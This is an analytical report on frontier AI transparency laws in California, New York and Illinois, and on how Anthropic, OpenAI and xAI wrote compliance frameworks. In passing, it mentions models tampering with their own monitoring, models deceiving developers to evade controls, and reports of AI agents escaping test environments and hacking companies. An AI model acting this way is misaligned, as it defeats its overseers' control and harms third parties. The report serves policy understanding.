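1. taking account of national and international standards and of accepted industry practice;
2. setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities and testing whether a model has reached them;
3. applying safeguards in response to the test results;
4. reviewing the results and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company;
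5. using outsiders to assess the risks and the safeguards;
6. revising the framework, and deciding when a model has changed enough to need a new transparency report;
7. protecting the weights of unreleased models from theft and tampering;
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
9. making sure, through internal governance, that staff carry out these processes;
10. managing catastrophic risks from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets round the company's oversight.

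The tenth subject is included because a model can be dangerous before any customer has access to it. For instance, a company might use an unreleased model to write much of the company's code, which would give the model a chance to tamper with the systems that monitor it.

SB 53 requires a description of each subject but sets no standard for any of them. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, developers have to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks. On this reading, a company that never used outside testers could comply with the fifth item by disclosing that fact, much as it could under the Seoul commitments. The statute also has no equivalent of the EU Code's rule that a company may proceed with a model only if it has found the risks acceptable, so a developer has to hold back a dangerous model only if it has promised to in its own framework.

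### What companies must publish and report after that

Publishing the framework is the start of a series of duties. Some of them also apply to frontier developers below the revenue threshold.

| Duty | Timing | Who must do it |
|---|---|---|
| Review the framework and update it "as appropriate" | At least once a year | Large frontier developers |
| Publish a material change to the framework, with a justification | Within 30 days | Large frontier developers |
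| Publish a transparency report on a new or substantially modified model | By the time of release | All frontier developers, with more detail from large ones |
| Send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company sets | Large frontier developers |
| Report a critical safety incident | Within 15 days of discovering it, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | All frontier developers |

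A company must publish its framework, any revised versions and its transparency reports "clearly and conspicuously" on its website, so sending copies only to people who ask would not comply. The yearly review of the framework does not have to result in changes.

Because companies have 30 days to publish a material change to their framework, they can release a model under the new version before publishing that version. If a developer loosens a threshold on 1 June and releases a model under the new threshold on 10 June, it can wait until 1 July, three weeks after the release, to publish the revised framework and its reasons. The statute does not settle whether the company must follow the old version in the meantime, and it does not define a "material" change.

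The transparency report limits this problem because developers must publish it by the time they release the model. Every frontier developer must include basic facts such as the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, say how much outside evaluators were involved, and describe the other steps it took to follow its framework. A reader of the June report might therefore notice that the company had applied a different threshold. Companies can put all this in the system card or model card that many already publish with a new model.

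A developer must publish a transparency report only when it makes a model available to others, so a model used only by its own staff does not need one. The developer must send summaries of the risks from internal use to the California Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency. An earlier version of the bill would have made assessments of these models public. Under the enacted version, the summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law. Outsiders may therefore learn least about a company's most advanced models just after it builds them.

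SB 53 also leaves many incidents outside its reporting requirement. Developers must report the theft of a frontier model's weights, or a loss of control over a model, only if it causes death, bodily injury or harm on the scale of a catastrophic risk. However, they must report a model that deceives them to get around controls or monitoring even if it does no harm, provided that the deception happened outside a test designed to provoke it and showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

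### How a company's own words become binding

SB 53 sets no safety standards, so it constrains companies mainly through two clauses about what they have written or said. The first requires a large developer to "comply with" the framework it publishes, and the developer can be penalized if it doesn't. Under the second, no frontier developer may say anything materially false or misleading about how much catastrophic risk its models pose or how it manages that risk. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about whether they are following their framework.

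A company might promise in its framework that outside experts will test every new model for its ability to help make biological weapons. If it releases a model without those tests, it breaks the law, even if the model turns out to be harmless. If it then announces that it followed its framework, it probably breaks the law again.

The second clause has an exception for good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances, so a company does not violate it through an honest mistake about a model's abilities if it had sensible grounds for the claim. But the ban also covers statements outside the framework, including blog posts, interviews and testimony. This matters for companies that keep a voluntary policy alongside a separate compliance framework, as Anthropic and OpenAI do. Such a company can depart from its voluntary policy without breaching the duty to comply, which covers only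 the frontier AI framework. However, it risks violating the ban if it falsely tells the public that it is following the voluntary policy and the statement concerns how it manages catastrophic risk.

These clauses give companies a reason to promise less. A company that commits to outside testing in its framework takes on a legal risk that it could almost entirely avoid by writing that it "may consider" outside testing. A company can also remove a promise that has become inconvenient, as long as it publishes the change and a justification. Anthropic argued in December 2025 that the law ensures that companies' transparency commitments "can't be abandoned quietly", but SB 53 still allows companies to abandon them publicly.

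### Redactions, penalties and who can enforce them

A company may redact its published documents where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the kind of information it removed and why, as far as the reasons for redacting allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. The statute does not give the attorney general a specific right to see that text, although SB 1047 would have.

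A large frontier developer can face a civil penalty if it:

- fails to publish or send a required document;
- makes a forbidden statement;
- fails to report an incident;
- fails to follow its own framework.

The fine for violating SB 53 depends on how severe the violation is, up to $1 million per violation. Only the attorney general can sue to collect it. The penalty clause does not cover smaller frontier developers, so SB 53 sets no fine for those that fail to publish the transparency reports it requires of them.

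These are small sums for the companies involved. The maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2% of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold, and 0.001% for a company with revenue of $100 billion. The EU can fine a provider up to 3% of its turnover. The gap might narrow if a court counted each day of non-compliance, or each misleading statement, as a separate violation, but the statute has no rule for counting violations. A lawsuit could also hurt a company, for instance by forcing it to defend its safety practices in court or by worrying its customers.

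The attorney general would also need to find out about a violation, and without auditors, the best sources are probably the company's own staff. SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a breach of the law or a serious danger to the public. Large developers must give these employees an anonymous way to raise concerns internally and send monthly updates on how the company is handling those concerns. Legislators removed contractors from the protection, so it does not cover an outside specialist a company hires to test a model.

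### Ninety-four days' notice

SB 53 took effect 94 days after Newsom signed it. That interval doesn't appear to have been based on how long companies would need. GovBuddy's *SB 53* explains that most Californian laws take effect on 1 January of the year after the governor signs them, unless they contain an urgency clause or set their own date. SB 53 does neither for its framework duties.

SB 53 had no grace period like the EU's year without enforcement, so the attorney general could have sued a company on the first day the law was in effect. The legislature did not add a right to cure, which would have given companies at least 60 days to correct a violation before facing a penalty. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, had asked for one.

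Companies had somewhat more warning than 94 days. The July version of the bill already required large developers to have safety protocols, and the final amendments date from 5 September, 118 days before the law took effect. But companies could not be sure Newsom would sign the bill, because he had vetoed the previous one a year earlier. Even Anthropic, which had endorsed SB 53 and had been publishing a voluntary policy since 2023, announced its compliance framework only on 19 December. It was the first major developer to do so, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025).

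Companies that come under the law later get no preparation time either. A company that already meets the $500 million revenue threshold needs a framework as soon as it starts training a model intended to use more than 10^26 FLOP. A company that already has a frontier model, and whose revenue first exceeds $500 million in 2026, needs a framework from 1 January 2027.

SB 53 set the same date, 1 January 2026, for every developer it already covered, and required them to make their documents public. If the law influenced when companies published, their documents should cluster around that date, whereas EU submissions should not.

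### Too little or too much

Anthropic (2025) endorsed the bill on 8 September 2025, preferring disclosure to the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. It argued that as models become more powerful, companies have a growing incentive to cut back on safety and transparency because they may otherwise fall behind rivals, and that a common legal duty to disclose removes part of that incentive. The argument is plausible but applies only to disclosure, since two companies could both comply fully while one spent far less than the other on the safeguards it disclosed. Anthropic also had less to lose than most companies, because it was already publishing most of what the law would require.

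It wanted the law to go further in some respects. It warned that a threshold based on computing power might miss some powerful models, and wanted developers to give more detail about their tests and safeguards. It also thought regulators should be able to update the rules. The legislature had just removed one such power, which would have let the attorney general adjust which developers the law covered.

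The three business groups that had asked for a right to cure also argued that coverage should depend on a model's risk and not on the company's size, since a small firm can build a dangerous model. They could have cited the California report, which called thresholds based on general features of a developer "generally undesirable" and gave the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example of a firm they might miss. The legislature largely conceded the point. It acknowledged in the statute's findings that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future and may need further legislation, but it still chose to spare small companies. The groups also objected to a fine of up to $1 million for what might be a paperwork error, although the statute ties the amount to the severity of the violation.

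Other critics thought the law did too little to check what companies disclose. Singer and Phillips-Robins noted the loss of the audits and warned that the high threshold for reporting incidents could make it harder for governments to deal with future harms. A year later, *Trust but Verify* concluded that California still needed stronger arrangements for evaluating models and better information about serious incidents. Scott Singer was a lead writer of both the 2025 California report and *Trust but Verify*, so this criticism comes partly from someone who helped design the approach and wants it to work.

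OpenAI had lobbied against the bill in 2025, but by August 2026 it was also asking California to strengthen the law, according to Fortune (2026). Its models had hacked the AI platform Hugging Face the month before. One expert told Fortune that tougher rules might also help OpenAI keep its lead by hindering competitors.

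## New York's RAISE Act and its January 2027 deadline

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027, a year after SB 53. It requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a frontier AI framework with the same contents as California's. The legislature first passed a stricter version, but Governor Kathy Hochul had much of it replaced with California's wording. Most of New York's remaining additions are outside the framework, including a specialist regulator and a much shorter deadline for reporting incidents.

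### How the date moved

The legislature passed the act in June 2025, three months before California's legislature passed SB 53, but Governor Hochul did not sign it until 19 December, after SB 53 had become law. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, she reportedly threatened to veto the act unless she could replace its entire text with SB 53's. She and Alex Bores, the bill's Assembly sponsor, agreed on a compromise that kept several of New York's own provisions.

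Hochul therefore signed the original text on the understanding that legislators would soon amend it. In her accompanying memorandum, she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* reports. Legislators introduced the amendment on 6 January 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* records that the Assembly passed it on 11 March and that Hochul signed it on 27 March.

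The original act was due to take effect on 19 March 2026, ninety days after it became law. The amendment, according to the New York State Senate's text, changed this date to 1 January 2027. Hochul signed the amendment eight days after the original date, so the stricter original act may technically have been in force for about a week.

Under the enacted text, the RAISE Act's duties and penalties start on the same day in January 2027, whereas the EU's duties applied for a year before enforcement began. Some accounts are less clear about the date. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reported in November that the act "takes effect" as the state began registering companies. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* says New York delayed enforcement to January 2027, which could suggest that the duties already apply.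 Companies had 280 days' notice of the final rules, about three times the 94 days they had for SB 53.

### What the amendment changed

The table draws on the statute and on the comparison in Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*.

| Subject | Original RAISE Act | Amended RAISE Act | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required document | Safety and security protocol | Frontier AI framework | Same as amended act |
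| Who must write it | Developers that spent over $5 million on computing for one frontier model and over $100 million in total | Frontier developers whose group had over $500 million in revenue the year before | Same as amended act |
| Frontier model | Over 10^26 FLOP and over $100 million in computing costs, or distilled from a frontier model | Over 10^26 FLOP | Same as amended act |
| Scale of harm | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Same as amended act |
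| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No |
| Ban on releasing a model that creates an unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No |
| Whistleblower protection specific to frontier AI | Yes, including contractors | No | Yes, for certain employees |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million per violation |

The new revenue test matters most for young companies. A start-up might spend $150 million on computing to train a model above 10^26 FLOP before it has sold anything. The original act would have required it to write a protocol and hire an auditor every year. The amended act requires it to publish basic facts about its model and report critical safety incidents, but not to have a framework. As in California, the attorney general could not seek a fine if the start-up ignored those duties.

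The amendment also dropped the provision covering models made by distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the outputs of a stronger one. Distillation can produce a capable model with much less computing power, so the provision could have covered some capable models that fall below a FLOP threshold.

The largest loss was probably the original act's ban on a large developer releasing a frontier model if doing so would "create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". A company could have broken this rule even while fully following its own protocol. New York, like California, now lets the company decide in its framework when to withhold a model.

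In the amendment's findings, the legislature acknowledged that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" safety frameworks as an industry best practice, but complained that not all developers gave the public consistent and sufficient information. This fits a wider pattern that the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, identified in *Toward a Federal Framework*. The state bills with the strictest requirements for developers failed, while more modest ones that mirrored what companies already did became law.

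### What New York adds to California's rules

California sends incident reports to its disaster agency, whereas New York has created a dedicated office inside its Department of Financial Services, which has regulated companies' cybersecurity for almost a decade. The office is called Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), and large frontier developers each pay a proportionate share of its running costs. From January 2028, DIGIT must publish a yearly report with any changes to the law that it recommends and anonymised information about incidents.

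The office can also make rules to implement the act, a broad power that no Californian agency has under SB 53. The limits of this power are less clear. Morrison Foerster reads the statute as allowing the office to impose additional reporting or publication requirements, but the text provides only that the office "may consider" them. The statute's examples include having companies send their frameworks to the office and requiring more information after an incident. Because the examples all concern information, the office probably could not use this clause to set safety standards or bring back the ban on risky releases.

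The sharpest practical difference is the deadline for reporting a critical safety incident, which is 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California. Suppose that at noon on Monday 1 March 2027 a company discovers that a model has deceived it to evade its monitoring, outside any test and in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The company must report to New York by noon on Thursday 4 March, but has until 16 March to tell California. Delaying a formal conclusion wouldn't give it more time in New York, because the 72 hours also run from when it knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred.

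New York copied California's narrow definition of an incident, so the faster deadline does not apply to more incidents. It also kept a 24-hour deadline for the most urgent cases, but a company that has alerted the police must still report to the office within 72 hours, according to Wiley.

New York also bars large frontier developers from developing, releasing or operating a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement, which they must renew at least every two years. The statement must name every owner of 5% or more of a privately held company, or 50% or more of a publicly traded one. The office can fine a company $1,000 for each day without a statement. That is $365,000 a year, which is trivial for a company of this size, but Wiley reads the attorney general's larger penalties as covering a missing statement too.

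The office must publish a list of the companies that have registered. This list may be more useful to outsiders than the statements themselves, because New York and California define a large frontier developer in the same way. It is unclear whether SB 53 covers Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia, but if one of them registers in New York, it is almost certainly covered in California as well. A company's absence from the list would be weaker evidence that SB 53 doesn't cover it, since New York's law applies only to models that are at least partly developed, released or operating in the state.

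### What a company that follows SB 53 must still change

Such a company has to change very little in its framework. Morrison Foerster concludes that the two laws "mandate identical frontier AI frameworks and transparency reports". Both laws require the framework to cover the same ten subjects, define catastrophic risk the same way, require a yearly review and allow 30 days to publish a material change. Neither requires the framework to name the statute it was written for, so one document can serve both states.

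The passage on critical safety incidents is the most likely to need rewriting. If a company's framework describes a procedure built around California's 15-day reporting deadline, the company needs a faster procedure for New York and should describe it in the framework. If the change is material, the company has 30 days to publish the revised framework, so it could publish a 1 January revision as late as 31 January.

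Outside the framework, the company must also register, pay its share of the office's costs and name three contacts for official inquiries. It must also send the office summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Cooley treats this duty as the same as California's, but the texts differ slightly. Both states set a default of every three months, but California lets the company choose another reasonable schedule, while New York requires the office to agree to one. Davis Wright Tremaine suggests that companies consider asking for a less frequent schedule.

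The RAISE Act's duties add to those under other laws, so a company that broke its framework could face lawsuits in both California and New York for the same violation. The combined maximum penalty would be $2 million for a first violation and $4 million for a later one.

This makes January 2027 a poor test of whether legal deadlines cause companies to publish. Companies that already comply with SB 53 have no new document to write, so a lack of new frameworks that month would not show that they were ignoring New York's law. If a company did publish its first framework then, the more likely explanation would be that it had only just crossed the thresholds or was late in complying with SB 53.

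### Preparations by December 2026

The state left much of its own preparation until the autumn. On 21 September, Hochul announced the office's first full-time employee, Marc Gilman (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). Gilman, a technology lawyer and former head of compliance at the AI security company Theta Lake, will oversee the introduction of the act as deputy director. The office opened its registration portal on 10 November. A week later, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the act and other AI safety laws, but was still hiring staff for it (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*).

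The office does not appear to have proposed any rules by early December, so companies will probably start under the statute alone, though that may soon change. Hochul said at the September announcement that the state could investigate safeguards such as a "kill switch" for shutting a model down. This idea was once part of SB 1047, but CSIS's analysis through June 2026 found that it had lost support and that no newer state bill contained it. Interest revived after several AI agents broke out of test environments and hacked other companies. Governor Newsom and two members of Congress, one from each party, have also proposed measures that include a kill switch.

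New York is also building some capacity to test models. In November it launched a research centre at Binghamton University, which will use computing power from the state's Empire AI initiative, according to News 12's *New York launches first-in-the-nation AI research institute to test powerful systems* (2026). Chip Dispatch puts the centre's funding at $55 million. The RAISE Act does not give the state a right of access to companies' models, so the centre would presumably need their cooperation to test unreleased ones.

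### Illinois and the federal challenge

Illinois has enacted a similar law, SB 315, which Chip Dispatch reports will start in 2027. It shares the basic structure of the California and New York laws but also requires outside evaluation, according to CSIS. Legislators in California and New York had considered such a requirement but removed it. A company that already complies with SB 53 may therefore have to change more for Illinois than for New York, because disclosing that it uses no outside evaluators would no longer be enough. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, groups the three laws together and supports mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes too quickly for prescriptive rules.

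The federal government has tried to override state AI laws, so far without success. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on them and dropped it. That December, President Trump signed an executive order against them, a week before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, as Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) noted. The order set up a task force to challenge state laws in court and threatened to restrict some federal funding. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to pass a light national law that would displace state ones. Davis Wright Tremaine thinks the New York and California laws could be prime targets. Cooley explains that both remain in force unless Congress or a court acts, and neither Congress nor a court appears to have done so by early December 2026. The White House still held its position in September, when an official told Spangler that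 "a patchwork of conflicting state laws would undermine American innovation". That objection is weak for frameworks, since New York adopted California's requirements almost word for word. It is stronger against Illinois's compulsory evaluations, and it would become stronger if New York's office added requirements of its own.

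## What Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI published around the deadlines

Anthropic and xAI each published a framework for SB 53 in the last two weeks of December 2025, just before the law took effect. OpenAI does not appear to have named one until 28 May 2026. Of the three, only xAI published a new framework when the EU duties began in August 2025. By the end of June 2026, all three had public frameworks covering the four risks for which the EU Code requires risk tiers.

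Anthropic and OpenAI now each keep a voluntary policy and a separate compliance framework. Anthropic's are the Responsible Scaling Policy and the Frontier Compliance Framework, and OpenAI's are the Preparedness Framework and the Frontier Governance Framework. xAI appears to keep a single document, which it rewrites.

| Date | Document | Law named and reason given | Other events near the date |
|---|---|---|---|
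| 20 August 2025 | xAI, Risk Management Framework | Unclear | EU duties had begun 18 days earlier |
| 19 December 2025 | Anthropic, Frontier Compliance Framework | SB 53, which would soon require it | Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act the same day |
| 30 December 2025 | xAI, Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework | SB 53, to comply with it | None known |
| 24 February 2026 | Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0 | No legal duty; Anthropic thought its old commitments unworkable alone | Anthropic was struggling to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold |
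| March 2026 | Anthropic, Frontier Compliance Framework, revised | Reason unclear | EU enforcement was about five months away |
| 2 April to 8 July 2026 | Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.1 to 3.4 | No legal duty; mostly clarifications and changes to oversight | Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June |
| 28 May 2026 | OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | SB 53 and the EU Code, to explain how OpenAI meets them | EU enforcement was 66 days away |
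| 30 June 2026 | xAI, Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework, rewritten | EU Code; no reason given for the rewrite | EU enforcement was 33 days away |

### Anthropic writes a framework for SB 53

Anthropic announced on 21 July 2025 that it would sign the EU Code, according to CADE's *Anthropic to sign EU’s General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. It said the Code advanced principles of transparency and accountability that Anthropic had long supported. It did not publish a new framework for the EU, and the Code did not clearly require it to. When the Future of Life Institute (2025) compared companies' frameworks that November, Anthropic's was still version 2.2 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, from May.

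SB 53 did require publication. On 19 December, thirteen days before the law took effect, Anthropic released the Frontier Compliance Framework. Anthropic gave the law as its reason and said the document would also serve "other regulatory requirements". The framework covered cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; and sabotage by AI systems and loss of control over them. It set out capability tiers for these risks and described how Anthropic approaches safeguards, protects model weights and responds to incidents.

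Two other political events happened near that date, but neither explains the document well. President Trump had signed his order against state AI laws a week earlier, which if anything gave companies a reason to wait. Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act the same day, but Anthropic did not mention New York in its announcement. It did ask Congress there for a national law with similar duties, limited to the largest developers.

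Anthropic described much of the new framework as an evolution of what it had done for years under the Responsible Scaling Policy, but it did not expand that policy to cover everything SB 53 requires. In the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company explains that it wants to keep the policy focused on the catastrophic risks it considers most important, and to deal with legal requirements that "exceed or differ from" the policy in separate documents.

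The separation has a legal advantage that Anthropic does not mention. If Anthropic had designated the Responsible Scaling Policy as its frontier AI framework under SB 53, California's attorney general could enforce every promise in it.

### Two meanings of catastrophic risk

The two documents use different definitions of the harm they are meant to prevent. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) quotes the March 2026 version of the Frontier Compliance Framework, which covers "foreseeable and material risks of large-scale harm" from the most advanced models. Such harm includes, but is not limited to, more than 50 deaths from a single incident or $1 billion in financial damage. The figures come from SB 53, but the words "not limited to" make Anthropic's definition somewhat wider than the statute's.

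The Responsible Scaling Policy uses "catastrophic risk" to mean much larger harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". Anthropic explains in a footnote that it uses the term in its plain meaning and leaves definitions like SB 53's to its compliance frameworks.

If criminals used a model to shut down a payment network and businesses lost $2 billion, the loss would be well above the figure in the Frontier Compliance Framework. But it would not destabilise the world, and the Responsible Scaling Policy has no threshold for cyberattacks. The table compares what the two documents covered by mid-2026.

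| Risk | Frontier Compliance Framework | Responsible Scaling Policy |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Yes | Yes, with separate thresholds for known and novel weapons |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | Yes | No threshold |
| Cyberattacks | Yes | No threshold |
| Harmful manipulation | Yes, since March 2026 | No threshold |
| Sabotage by AI systems | Yes | Yes |
| Automated research and development | Not a separate category | Yes |

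The last row shows why the voluntary policy isn't simply a narrower version of the compliance framework. Anthropic worries that if AI takes over AI research, every other danger could arrive much faster. It will treat the threshold as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost (within a factor of five), or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that probably include automation.

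Anthropic defines doubling as making two years of normal progress in one. In its example of a normal year, developers use three times as much computing power and make their algorithms three times as efficient, which multiplies the effective scale of their models by nine. At double speed, the effective scale would grow 81-fold in a year (9 × 9), not 18-fold. The danger from faster research does not obviously fall under SB 53, because the law's definition of catastrophic risk depends on a single incident.

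### Anthropic drops its unilateral commitment to pause

In earlier versions of the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic had committed to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its competitors did. If a model passed a capability threshold before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would have had to hold it back, even if rivals went ahead with equally dangerous models.

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, ended that commitment. Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. For models that could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, for example, Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its existing protections, such as filters that block dangerous answers. It recommends that every frontier developer go further and make a strong argument that its model will not make individuals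 or small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects to meet this recommendation itself but writes that it "cannot commit" to following the industry recommendations unilaterally.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change:

- **Test results were often ambiguous.** Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But the tests do not show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were still unclear. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.
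- **Governments had moved slowly.** Anthropic had hoped that evidence from its thresholds would persuade them and other companies to act.
- **Some future safeguards might be impossible for one company.** It cited a RAND report which found that security strong enough to stop the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and will probably need help from national security agencies.

These reasons rest on the argument that if one careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful developers will set the pace, and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation has not yet arisen. Every leading developer could make the same argument about the others, and then nobody would pause. Anthropic partly addresses this problem with commitments that depend on its competitors. It promises to stay in line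 with its industry recommendations in scenarios where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. To be confident of that, it would need good information about rivals' safeguards, and companies now publish only some of it.

Outside reactions differed. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, concluded that, on balance, it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow. It added that the overall effect would depend on how Anthropic carried out the changes and how other companies responded. The Future of Life Institute wants Anthropic to reverse the change.

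Progress in Anthropic's own models explains the date better than any legal deadline. SB 53 had been in force for almost eight weeks, and EU enforcement was more than five months away. On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) recorded in its log of policy changes that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating AI research, but that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later it released the new policy, saying that it wanted to restructure the old one before reaching the higher levels.

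Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework remained in force throughout. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it addresses the Californian, New York and EU requirements through public documents that include this framework. It revised the framework in March, and the Future of Life Institute marks harmful manipulation as a new category in that version. SB 53 doesn't cover manipulation, so Anthropic probably added the category for the EU Code.

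The Code also limits what Anthropic gained by dropping the commitment. As a signatory, Anthropic must still find a model's systemic risks acceptable before going ahead, and be ready to justify that judgement to the AI Office. This requirement resembles the commitment it dropped from its voluntary policy, because neither depends on what competitors do.

Version 3.0 also added duties. Anthropic must now publish a Risk Report every three to six months assessing the overall danger from its models, and submit it to outside review in certain circumstances. It must also publish a roadmap of safety goals and grade its own progress. Anthropic calls these goals public but nonbinding, and says the approach borrows from the transparency laws it had been advocating.

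Anthropic revised the policy four more times between April and July. Version 3.1, on 2 April, clarified the definition of doubled progress and stated that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate. This did not restore any commitment, because a company always has that freedom. Version 3.2, on 29 April, gave more power to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of Anthropic's directors. The Trust can now request outside reviews of Risk Reports and must approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. Version 3.3, on 26 May, changed the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons and the rules for updating risk assessments between regular reports. Anthropic did not link any of these three versions to a legal requirement. Version 3.4 followed on 8 July.

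### OpenAI starts with its Preparedness Framework

At the start of this period, OpenAI already had the second version of its Preparedness Framework, dated 15 April 2025, the update it had promised before the Paris summit. OpenAI published this version before the EU published the final Code and California passed SB 53, so it cannot have written it to match the final text of either.

The second version of OpenAI's framework tracks three kinds of risk: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI systems that improve themselves. It leaves other risks, such as nuclear threats and a model's ability to act alone for long periods, for further research. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, according to the Future of Life Institute.

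OpenAI seems to have relied on its Preparedness Framework when SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. The main evidence comes from a dispute in February, when the Midas Project accused it of releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the framework required. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the company said it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53". In its defense, OpenAI explained how it read the framework, whose wording it called ambiguous, and did not point to a separate framework for California.

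If the Preparedness Framework was OpenAI's frontier AI framework at that time, it didn't fully match the statute. An attack that killed 200 people would be well above SB 53's threshold of 50 deaths but far below the thousands in OpenAI's definition. The financial thresholds differ even more, since OpenAI's hundreds of billions of dollars is at least a hundred times SB 53's $1 billion. These differences gave OpenAI a good reason to write a second document. They don't prove that it had failed to comply, because a company may use a higher figure to set its priorities and still cover smaller harms in practice.

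### One OpenAI document for California and Brussels

OpenAI published that document, the Frontier Governance Framework, on 28 May 2026, nearly five months after SB 53 took effect. OpenAI says it is meant to explain how the company's practices "align with emerging legal requirements". In the announcement, OpenAI names SB 53 and the EU Code and says the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

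The new framework serves in California as OpenAI's frontier AI framework and in the EU as the public summary of a Safety and Security Framework whose full text OpenAI has not published. OpenAI had to publish a framework for California anyway, so using it in the EU as well took little extra work.

OpenAI merges the EU and California requirements by using the EU's term "systemic risk" to cover California's "catastrophic risk" as well. The combined definition includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. It also covers the Code's four compulsory risks, and the entry on loss of control adds SB 53's list of crimes a model might commit without human direction.

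OpenAI sets three tiers of capability for most of these risks:

| Risk | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Help equivalent to public resources, or technical help with known methods | Removes bottlenecks that stop small groups from expanding their attacks | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Little advantage over public information, or minor help for experts | Meaningful help for novices in creating known biological or chemical threats | Helps experts develop highly dangerous new threats, or completes the making of a biological threat without human help |
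| Loss of control | Completes complex tasks but remains below expert level; deceives only when heavily prompted | Matches an expert on long tasks and can reliably evade detection | Exceeds the best experts on most complex projects, and monitoring can't rule out that it is evading control |
| Harmful manipulation | None | None | None |

For weapons risks, OpenAI has mostly put the rules from its existing Preparedness Framework into the format the Code requires. Tier 2 has the same test as the framework's High level, and tier 3 largely repeats its Critical level.

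OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory. It argues that monitoring how people use a released model works better against influence campaigns than testing the model beforehand. The argument is reasonable, since the same persuasive paragraph can be harmless in one setting and part of a campaign in another. But the Code requires risk tiers for manipulation, and OpenAI's public document contains none, though the full version for the AI Office may include them.

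OpenAI also says less about safeguards than about capabilities. It promises not to release a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, but does not list the protections required for each tier. For instance, the safeguard at issue in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute has no direct counterpart in the new document. OpenAI's only statement on outside testing is that it "may solicit and obtain input from external experts". The Future of Life Institute describes the company's external testing as strong, so OpenAI does more in this area than it commits to.

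Parts of OpenAI's framework follow the legal timetables closely. OpenAI will publish material updates, with their justifications, within 30 days, the period set by SB 53. It will consider updating reports on its most capable models every six months, as the Code requires, and will review the whole framework at least every 12 months. The framework names OpenAI OpCo LLC as the responsible company for California and OpenAI Ireland Limited, whose board oversees systemic risk, for the EU.

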